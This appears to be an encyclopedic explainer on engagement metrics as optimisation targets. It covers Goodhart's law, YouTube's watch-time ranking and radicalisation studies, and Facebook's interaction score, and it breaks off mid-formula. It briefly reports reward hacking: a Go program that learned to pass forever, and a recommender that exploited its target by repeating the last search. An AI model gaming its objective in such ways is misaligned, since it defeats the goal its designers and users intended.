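# Engagement metrics as optimisation targets, and how people exploit them

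## How an engagement metric becomes a target

An engagement metric is a count of what users do with online content, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments or plays. Most large platforms feed these counts into a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Some also use them to divide money among creators, meaning the people, companies or automated operations that supply content. Once a company tries to make one of these counts as large as possible, directly or through an algorithm, it becomes an optimisation target.

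Companies would mostly like to know whether people are satisfied, but satisfaction is hard to observe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a platform company may care about advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps civic aims. None of these helps an algorithm decide which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace so small a choice to its long-run effect. Clicks and minutes of viewing are available immediately for every item on the screen and are easy to count. They are also roughly related to revenue, since an engaged user is more likely to return and see more advertisements or, on a subscription service, to keep paying.

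Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Proxies are also common outside the internet. Rachel Thomas, who works on data ethics, gives examples in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019): test scores stand in for good teaching, and arrests for crime.

### One number in three roles

On a hypothetical video service, minutes watched is first the quantity that a model learns to predict. Engineers train the model on a log of past viewing, where an ignored video counts as zero minutes and a video abandoned after a minute counts as one minute. According to Narayanan, most recommenders base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves behind a record of more than half a million videos.

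Training only makes the model's predictions of viewing time more accurate. The service pushes viewing time up when it uses those predictions to rank videos. Software first cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, the model estimates how many minutes this viewer would watch each one, and the service lists them from the highest estimate down, with some adjustment for variety. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on video A and would then watch for 2 minutes, and a 4% chance of clicking on video B and would then watch for 9. The expected minutes are 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 for A and 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 for B, so the service puts B first, whereas a service that ranked by clicks would put A first. Neither ranking accounts for whether the viewer would afterwards be glad to have seen either video.

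The third role of an engagement metric is to determine pay. Some services share advertising revenue with creators or divide subscription money by the minute, page or play, so creators' income depends on a count of use. These payments are based on what users actually did, not on a prediction, though what users did depends a good deal on what the ranking showed them. Not every platform uses the same number for all three roles, but where one does, a creator who learns how to raise that number gains both audience and money.

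### The claim in the fast.ai textbook

In *Data Ethics*, a chapter of fast.ai's 2020 deep learning textbook, Jeremy Howard, Sylvain Gugger and Thomas partly blame the problems with YouTube's recommender on "the centrality of metrics in driving a financially important system". A financially important system here is one whose metric determines who receives substantial money or attention. They write that an algorithm will do everything it can to optimise its metric, which tends to produce edge cases that people will search for and exploit. An edge case here is a situation the designers did not plan for, in which the metric rises without advancing the goal behind it.

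The passage makes two claims, one about software and one about people, and either could be true without the other. A recommender might drift towards material that viewers regret without any creator pushing it there, and creators might exploit a ranking rule that works as its designers intended. Howard, Gugger and Thomas describe the pattern as a tendency, and even for YouTube they write only of "signs" that outsiders had exploited the system. That caution is reasonable for a textbook, but it leaves open how often the pattern occurs and how much of it comes from the algorithm.

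### Goodhart's law

The underlying idea is older than recommender systems. In the early 1970s central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply, which was more manageable. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had, until then, moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he proposed a "law" that a steady pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015) he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

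Goodhart's memoir of British credit policy, *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), illustrates how such a collapse can happen. One way to restrain lending was to require banks to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets and then reduce the supply of those assets. But some private commercial bills counted as liquid. A bank could create more of these bills by shifting its interest rates so that customers borrowed through them instead of through ordinary loans. It could then meet the required ratio and keep lending.

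The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and more sweeping, because it omits his "tend to".

Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it can fail.

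The *regressional* kind requires only an imperfect proxy. The metric can be written as M = G + E, where G is the goal and E is everything else that moves the count. Choosing the items with the highest M selects for high G, but also for high E. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, which would end up with some tall people who play badly. In the simplest case, where G and E are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an item that scores 10 on the metric has an average G of 5, though the item with the highest M still has the highest expected G.

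*Extremal* failure occurs when pursuing high values of a metric leads outside the range where its relationship to the goal held. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a link between measured wind and storm damage that holds on ordinary days can fail in a hurricane.

In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples would still marry and have children without rings.

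*Adversarial* failure involves other people who have their own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) includes the standard story, from French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a metric depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal (E, in the notation above), and specifically on how readily that discrepancy takes extreme values. Under their weak law, pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal; under their strong law, it does harm. Long-tailed discrepancies, where very large errors are not so rare, make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. A proxy can therefore survive a good deal of optimisation if extreme errors are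 rare enough, a possibility Strathern's sentence leaves out. To find the distribution of E, however, a platform company would have to measure the goal, and it adopted a proxy because it could not.

### Discovery, adaptation and fraud

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic of an earlier version of the scheme objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful as a category. The objection has some merit for platforms, because the label would group a creator who pads out a video with the operator of ten thousand fake accounts. It also helps to distinguish both from the algorithm, which can find an unintended strategy without anyone scheming.

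Advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus are an example of such a discovery. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if even one viewer in a thousand clicks on a disgusting picture out of morbid curiosity, the software counts the advertisement as a success. The people who recoil and leave the page do not show up in the click rate. Narayanan thinks these advertisements almost certainly came out of automatic optimisation, which advertisers then learned to exploit. Researchers call the purely algorithmic version "reward hacking". For example, a program modelled on AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, learned to pass its turn forever when the rules allowed passing. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite that case but focus mainly on systems where human and algorithmic behaviour mix.

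Adaptation means changing what one makes or does in response to the metric while keeping to the rules. American universities do this with college rankings. According to the blog Experimental History, Baylor University paid first-year students to retake an admissions test, and some universities cap classes at 19 students because the ranking rewards classes of under 20. Some adaptation serves the goal. For example, a teacher who finds a clearer way to explain fractions will also raise test scores. *Gaming* means raising the metric by means that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule. Paying students to retake a test is therefore gaming, even though it is legal. The 19-student cap is harder to classify, because a class of 19 is still fairly small.

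Fraud is gaming that involves deception about the count itself. Teachers and principals in several American states altered their pupils' test scores after officials began to judge teachers by them, and online marketplaces sell fake reviews and followers. Much gaming involves no fraud, so a company that only hunts for fake accounts will miss it.

In practice the lines can be hard to draw from outside. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals in the 2000s, which worked under a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room. Others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours, whereas only 69% of patients gave that answer in a survey. The gap is a strong hint that something had gone wrong with the measure,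 but it cannot show how much came from false reporting and how much from clever but permitted ways of starting and stopping the clock. (Patients' memories of a wait are not perfect either.)

### Two feedback loops

Recommenders keep learning, so they are subject to feedback loops, in which a system's output changes the behaviour or data it learns from next. Without this continued learning, a single exploit would do limited harm.

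One feedback loop starts with the recommender, which decides much of what people come across and so can watch. Engineers train the next model on the log of their viewing, so an early skew can grow. The fast.ai chapter gives a simple example from Evan Estola, an engineer at Meetup, a service for finding local events. Men showed more interest than women in technology events. A recommender trained on this difference would suggest fewer such events to women, fewer women would hear of them and attend, and the difference would look larger in the next round of data. His team kept gender out of that part of the model to prevent the loop from starting. When the metric is time, heavy users also have more influence because they supply more of the minutes, and the chapter describes a spiral of this kind with conspiracy videos on YouTube.

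Such a loop can occur without viewers. The chapter's example comes from Aurélien Géron, who led YouTube's video classification team from 2013 to 2016. He described software that judged a video's topic partly by its channel and a channel's topic partly by its videos. A cooking video whose description named the camera might be classified as photography, which could lead the software to misclassify the channel and then its later videos. The remedy was to classify each channel from its videos, using video labels that ignored the channel.

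The other loop works through what creators make. They see which items the ranking spread widely and make more like them, which changes the pool of items the recommender chooses and learns from. Narayanan notes, for instance, that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. The pressure to copy one's own hits must be considerable. In figures from 2022 that he cites, the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos received 76% of its views, and the most popular video had on average 64 times the views of the median one. But he also stresses that nobody can predict very well which post will spread. A creator who copies last month's success may be copying something that spread by chance, and even a false belief about "what the algorithm likes" can shape a lot of content.

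Because both loops run together, it may not be possible to say whether users or the algorithm caused a given result. Narayanan attributes many of these effects to the interaction between users and the algorithm. He thinks researchers are far from being able to observe the loops in full, partly because platforms give them too little access.

### The general case against relying on metrics

Thomas and Uminsky argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, and that even specialists can miss the difference. Researchers who looked for early signs of stroke in medical records found that accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, though none of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the diagnosis code, not who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely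 learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Thomas and Uminsky add that online metrics have a further weakness, because companies collect them in environments designed to be addictive, where a click is poor evidence of what someone would choose under better conditions.

Thomas and Uminsky also consider it almost inevitable that people will game a metric, particularly one that carries too much power. Their evidence is too weak to support so confident a claim. Their examples, which include hospitals and schools, are all conspicuous failures. These show that gaming happens in very different institutions, but not how often, because there is no matching list of metrics that worked. Thomas and Uminsky do not want to abolish metrics, but they object to relying on one too heavily. Machine learning worries them more than older forms of management because training a model means reducing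 a numerical loss, which inherently makes a measure the target.

Finally, metrics favour the short term because short-term quantities are much easier to measure. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of its long-term relationships with them, and put its staff under intense pressure to increase it. Employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent. A news site that ranks articles by clicks has a milder form of the same problem. It knows within hours how many people opened a long investigative article, but may never find out whether the reporting helped to change a law.

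## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube ranked search results and suggestions to increase views. A view starts with a click, and people decide whether to click largely from the title and thumbnail. Creators choose both, so they could use a misleading thumbnail to get more views even if the video was poor. In an August 2012 post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its old ranking had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that kept people watching.

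The new target was watch time, the minutes that viewers spend on a video or in a viewing session. YouTube applied it to suggested videos in March 2012 and began to adjust its search rankings later that year. The company said that it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and that it wanted to grow. Viewers already watched over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day. Longer viewing would also bring in more revenue for creators.

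YouTube reported as evidence of success that total viewing time had risen immediately and that average view duration had improved. The first figure is the new target and the second is closely related to it, so they show only that the ranking had raised watch time. The company would have needed a separate measure, such as a survey, to find out whether viewers were happier, and the post mentions none.

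Within about five months of the first change, creators had begun adapting their videos to the new metric. Some told YouTube that they were making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one. Others were making theirs longer because they thought a longer video would collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both. It explained that the ranking rewarded whatever a video added to the whole session, including the videos that the viewer watched afterwards, so neither shortening nor lengthening a video was sure to help.

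### How the ranking model worked

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described a later version of the recommender in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. This recommender had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from hundreds of billions of examples. One neural network picked the candidate videos and another ranked them.

The candidate network turned a person's recent viewing and searches, along with details such as location and age, into a list of numbers, *u*. It also learned a list of the same length, *v*, for every video. It then estimated the probability that the person would watch video *i* next as

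P(*i*) = exp(*vᵢ*·*u*) / Σⱼ exp(*vⱼ*·*u*),

where *vᵢ*·*u* is large if the video's list and the person's list point in a similar direction, and the sum runs over all the videos. A sum over millions of videos is slow to compute. During training the engineers therefore compared each video that someone had watched with only a few thousand others, which made the work over 100 times faster. When a person opened the site, the software skipped the probabilities and looked for the videos whose lists best matched the person's.

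In this stage, a completed video counted as a success. YouTube also had thumbs up, thumbs down and survey answers, but the engineers trained on viewing data because they had far more of it, especially for obscure videos that had received little feedback.

YouTube's engineers made other choices that limited the feedback loops common in recommenders. They took the same number of training examples from each user, so that a small group of very heavy viewers could not dominate the model. They also trained on videos that people had found outside the recommendations, including those embedded on other websites, because new content would have been hard to surface if the model had learned only from its own recommendations.

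YouTube's engineers also found a small case of a model exploiting its target. If someone has just searched for Taylor Swift, a model that uses this search to predict the next video they will watch will predict the videos on the search results page. The prediction is accurate, but a homepage that repeats the last search is useless, and it performed very badly. The engineers removed the information about the order of searches so that the model could no longer rely on the most recent one.

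The ranking network then scored each candidate by its expected watch time per impression, which is one showing of one video to one person. The engineers avoided ranking by clicks for the same reason YouTube had in 2012. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), The Morning Paper's summary of their work, quotes them as saying that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers do not finish.

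To predict minutes, they adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In its ordinary form it learns the odds of a click, which are the clicked impressions divided by the unclicked ones. The engineers gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time watched, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. If a video has *N* impressions and *k* clicks, and its viewers watch for *T* minutes in total, the model learns

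odds = *T* / (*N* − *k*) = (*T* / *N*) × 1 / (1 − *k*/*N*).

The first factor on the right, *T*/*N*, is the average number of minutes per impression, which is what the engineers wanted. The other factor is close to 1 when few people click.

In this invented example, the site shows three videos, A, B and C, 1,000 times each. B has a misleading thumbnail. C is the same as A, but its creator has padded it with a slow introduction and some repetition.

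| Video | Clicks | Average viewing per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | True minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 minutes | 200 | 200/960 = 0.208 | 0.200 |
| B | 100 | 30 seconds | 50 | 50/900 = 0.056 | 0.050 |
| C (A, padded) | 40 | 8 minutes | 320 | 320/960 = 0.333 | 0.320 |

Ranking by clicks favours B. Ranking by watch time puts A above B, as YouTube intended, but it puts C above both, although C contains nothing useful that A lacks. The padding helps C only if viewers stay. If the slow introduction drove away enough viewers to cut the average watch time to 4 minutes, C's odds would fall to 160/960, or 0.167, and A would win. If viewers sit through the filler because the title promised something at the end, all of that time counts towards C's watch time.

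This model also differs from the 2012 explanation, in which YouTube told creators that it cared about the whole session. The score in the example covers one video at a time. If C bored people so much that they closed the site afterwards, it could shorten sessions and still score well.

The approximation in the formula always overstates watch time more for videos that are clicked more often. In the table it overstates B's minutes by 11% and A's by 4%, too little to change their order. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that derives the method in full, includes a simulation with different click rates. With a click on one impression in a thousand, the model's estimate and the true average agreed to within about 0.1%. With a click on every second impression, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of about 6.3. The method suits a page of thumbnails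 that people mostly ignore, but would fail on a feed where most videos play automatically.

Before adopting a new version of the model, the engineers ran live experiments comparing it with the old one on click rates, watch time and other measures of engagement. Live tests were useful because laboratory tests did not always predict what happened on the site. But engagement was then both what the model was designed to increase and the main evidence that a new version was better, so a version that got viewers to sit through more padding could have passed.

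### Longer videos

Many more creators followed those who had bet on longer videos in 2012. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* reported that the comedian Cody Ko went from typically posting videos of six or seven minutes to posting videos of 12 to 16 minutes within a year. An executive at one digital video network called 10 to 16 minutes the sweet spot. Another network aimed for seven to 12 minutes, and its head of community development said the purpose was to generate watch time.

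Ko also had an advertising reason to make longer videos, because he could place several adverts in the middle of a video once it passed 10 minutes. He estimated that 60% of viewers would probably not see an advert at all, so extra slots made him more likely to earn something from a given view. YouTube had also begun to remove adverts from videos it considered unsuitable, and creators put more adverts in the videos that still qualified to guard against lost income. Fine Brothers Entertainment studied when its viewers stopped watching, then moved the advert in an 11-minute video from around the seventh or eighth minute to the fifth or sixth, when more people were still watching.

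A creator with a 9-minute video therefore had two reasons to lengthen it, and Digiday's interviews cannot separate their effects. The advert threshold would have encouraged longer videos even if the ranking had ignored length. Longer videos are also not necessarily padded. Ko found that his longer videos held viewers better, which he attributed to having room for more jokes. If he was right, his audience benefited from the extra minutes, and the change was a harmless adaptation. Adding repetition to get past the 10-minute mark would be gaming, but a system that counts minutes cannot distinguish it from adding jokes.

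### Elsagate

In 2017 parents and journalists drew attention to many videos that put children's characters, such as Spider-Man and Elsa from the Disney film *Frozen*, into violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing scenes. Some had slipped into YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. The affair became known as Elsagate.

Watch time can be a very poor proxy for satisfaction when the viewer is three years old. A small child may click on a familiar face and keep watching a frightening or senseless video, which the software records as a success. The adults whose judgement matters are often out of the room, and if they do switch the video off, the minutes already watched still count.

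It is less clear that watch time caused the videos. Creators earned advertising money from their viewers, and they could have copied one another's popular characters under almost any ranking that rewarded videos for attracting viewers. Some of the videos may have been pranks. Only YouTube has the figures needed to blame the recommender, which are how many children reached the videos through recommendations and whether disturbing scenes kept them watching longer than ordinary cartoons did.

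### Did Russia Today game the recommender?

The textbook by Howard, Gugger and Thomas raises the possibility that Russia Today, a broadcaster funded by the Russian state, manipulated YouTube's ranking. In April 2019 the American government published special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, was by then tracking them from outside. In his sample of 84,695 videos, a Russia Today video about the report was an extreme outlier in the number of channels that led viewers to it. The video had roughly 55,000 views. YouTube disputed his findings.

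Even if Chaslot counted correctly, a large number of recommendations does not prove that a creator gamed the system, because he counted only what the recommender did. A recommender can favour a video because it is new and on a subject that people are suddenly looking for. Covington and his colleagues built their system to favour recent uploads because users preferred them. Russia Today's viewers might also have watched its videos for a long time. And in a sample of tens of thousands of videos, one has to be recommended most, probably by a wide margin, since attention online is so uneven.

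Another difficulty with Chaslot's method is that an outside program can collect the recommendations beside a video, but does not record how often YouTube showed them to real people, whose viewing histories change what they see. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a comparison of methods for studying the site, concluded that neither a browser without a history nor YouTube's data service for programmers was a valid substitute for real users. The modest number of views fits this concern, since either few people saw all those recommendations or few viewers clicked on them.

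Evidence of gaming might instead be a burst of viewing from fake accounts, or similar reports from other broadcasters that held viewers just as long but received far fewer recommendations. YouTube has the records that could settle the question, but outsiders cannot confirm Chaslot's suspicion or check YouTube's denial.

### Did watch time lead viewers to extreme content?

Chaslot also charged, more broadly, that a system built to raise watch time will favour conspiratorial and divisive videos because they keep people on the site. Others added that it would recommend stronger and stronger versions of these videos, drawing viewers down a "rabbit hole". The algorithm would learn to do this without anyone gaming it.

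Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) believed that *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* was the first large quantitative study of radicalisation on the platform. It compared ordinary media channels with three political groups. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. The study covered 330,925 videos on 349 channels, with more than 72 million comments. People who at first commented only on channels in the two milder groups consistently began to comment on Alt-right channels later, and they made up a significant fraction of the Alt-right's commenters. This shift was much weaker among people who commented on media channels.

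This is good evidence that part of the audience moved, but a comment does not show how its writer found the video. Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues also collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, not based on any viewer's history. Alt-lite material was easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right videos could be reached only through YouTube's lists of related channels, not through its video recommendations.

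Other early work pointed the same way. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* counted seven studies of pathways to extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender. But "implicated" is a low bar. One of the six found that viewers could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, which does not tell us how many people did. By contrast, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that YouTube's recommendations favoured popular, mainstream channels over radical ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024).

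Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) built 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts with invented political tastes, for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and those videos did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed one recommendation after another. But a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. These results partly support the critics, but judging how far YouTube is to blame would also require knowing what the same viewers would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations, which the study did not measure.

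Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply that comparison. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 came from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched some far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Another always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, and the remaining two picked at random from the sidebar or the homepage.

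The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, on average, than the real person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but persisted on the homepage.

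This is strong evidence against the idea that a passive viewer in 2022 would drift towards extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the real person and the automated accounts "preference", but recommendations may account for part of it. YouTube may have recommended some of the 60 videos the real person watched, and earlier recommendations may have helped form that person's taste. So the experiment compares following YouTube's recommendations blindly with using the site normally, and cannot show what the person would have watched on a site with no recommender.

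In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 American participants opened and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. The researchers sorted political channels into "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as marginalised, and extremist ones. Only 15% of participants saw any video from an alternative channel, and 6% saw any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

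Chen and colleagues then applied increasingly strict definitions of a rabbit hole. Visits in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video made up 0.17% of all video visits. Counting only moves to a more extreme type of channel reduced the share to 0.07%. Excluding people who already subscribed to the channel left 0.02%, and excluding people who subscribed to any channel of that type left 0.01%, and these visits came from 3% of participants. Most of the audience reached alternative and extremist channels in other ways. About half of the views of these channels followed a visit to another website, and well over half came from the channel's subscribers.

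The strict definition is reasonable for a claim about unsuspecting viewers, but it excludes some cases that critics would want to count. Someone who was won over by a recommendation in 2017 and then subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a committed fan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and treat their figure as a lower bound. YouTube is so large that even a very small share of visits can involve many people.

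Neither study measured whether anyone's opinions changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants began with an assigned video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, two of the recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two opposed it. For others, three agreed and one opposed it. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose videos, and the researchers showed some of them a sequence that became steadily more extreme.

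The three-to-one mix changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose a larger share of liberal videos (by 6 percentage points) and conservatives a smaller share (by 12 points). The experiments could reliably detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates, both in the third experiment. Sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect either. However, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, on two familiar subjects, so the result does not rule out slow change over years or stronger effects on a few vulnerable people.

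Their incidental results on watch time were mixed. Slanted recommendations increased moderates' time on the site by 7.3 minutes in one experiment, after a liberal first video, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another, after a conservative one. A system that maximised watch time would tend to favour one-sided recommendations if they reliably kept people watching longer, but these results suggest that the effect depends on the viewer and the subject.

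The later work makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommender was leading ordinary viewers to extremism after 2019, but it reveals little about the earlier system that Chaslot criticised. In January 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce what it called borderline content, and it later claimed that this had halved the watch time such content received from recommendations. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked the claim against records of people's behaviour. The comments that Horta Ribeiro analysed include earlier years, but they do not show who or what led the commenters to the videos. Liu and colleagues tried to approximate the earlier system by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, but this could not recreate a system that had spent years learning each viewer's habits.

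Nobody has properly tested the claim that optimising for watch time drove large numbers of people to extreme views between 2012 and 2018. The studies that could have tested it began after YouTube had changed its recommendation system, and the company has not released the older records.

### From minutes to satisfaction

YouTube says it had begun moving away from pure watch time before the 2019 change. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) report a spokeswoman as saying that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It measured this using satisfaction signals (evidence of what users say they value, such as survey answers and "like" or "dislike" votes) and how often people shared a video.

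People familiar with the company's plans told Bergen and Shaw about two newer internal metrics. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people watching. Both metrics influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay, yet YouTube had not settled how to define quality. The quality metric also posed a commercial difficulty, because the company earned most when many people watched for a long time.

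Satisfaction signals are also proxies, and viewers can manipulate them. After YouTube released its own review of the year in December 2018, many people pressed "dislike" to protest against its policies towards creators. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that these signals can mislead even without manipulation. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes on its five latest videos, because most of its viewers agreed with it. A survey of those viewers would find them very satisfied, but no satisfaction survey would reach the other people whom critics feared the channel was harming.

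In 2019 YouTube was also hiring reviewers to train its software to judge quality. Software at the time could find every video about the moon landing, but could not easily identify those that denied it had happened.

As of February 2026, YouTube's help page for creators lists two goals for the recommender: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The recommender still uses watch time, along with how much of a video people finish, clicks, likes, shares, comments, survey answers and the "not interested" button. YouTube also advises creators on the page to think about their audience and stop worrying about the algorithm, much as it did in 2012.

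In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a YouTube director named Beaupré explains why the company no longer relies on watch time alone. He describes a viewer who stays with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes, and says the company does not want to assume "that all time is valuable". YouTube uses surveys to help distinguish satisfaction from time spent. Beaupré also says that the weight of each signal varies between people and even for the same person. This should make the ranking harder to game, because creators have no single number to chase, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether satisfaction counts for more than watch time.

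Beaupré's disappointed viewer is watching something like video C in the example above. A survey could distinguish C from A if enough of C's viewers said that the extra three minutes had wasted their time. But only 40 people clicked on C, and most viewers of most videos never give an opinion. YouTube has to estimate satisfaction with those videos from viewers' behaviour, including how long they stayed.

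## Facebook's score for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the page people see when they open the site. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would favour posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that found passive viewing, notably of video, was worse for well-being than contact with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. This looked like a better target than clicks or time spent, because Facebook said it had chosen it for users' well-being.

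Facebook also had a business reason, which became public in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on these documents to report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had for years been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out why the numbers had fallen, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

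Many of the documents are memos, presentations and message-board threads. They are good evidence of what employees measured and argued about, but outsiders cannot rerun the analyses and often know them only from a few sentences quoted in the press.

### How the score worked

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that Facebook employees had little more than a month to devise a numerical score for how meaningful an interaction was. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was responding than about the type of response. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends. The employees also studied experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used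 the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

The weights therefore combined how much people valued a response with how likely it was to make them post again. A kind comment probably does well on both measures, but an insult can also prompt its target to reply. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, thought the research looked limited because the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

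Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. These were the main weights in 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment, or reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* reports the 15 points for an ordinary comment, while Hagey and Horwitz give only the other three values. Metz writes that a comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

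Suppose post A receives 1,000 likes, and post B receives 100 likes and 50 long comments. Before any multiplier, their scores are

A = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

B = (100 × 1) + (50 × 30) = 1,600.

B wins with 150 responses to A's 1,000, and would still win with as few as 31 long comments. If all the responses to both posts come from strangers, the scores fall to 300 for A and 480 for B, so B still wins. The multiplier changes the order only when the relationships differ. If friends liked A and strangers responded to B, A would win by 1,000 to 480. The multiplier could therefore help keep a friend's popular photograph ranked above an argument among strangers, but not above one among friends or relatives.

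Points counted afterwards told Facebook how well the feed was doing. To rank a post that someone had not yet seen, the software had to predict the points. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reconstructs the formula roughly as

score = closeness × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …),

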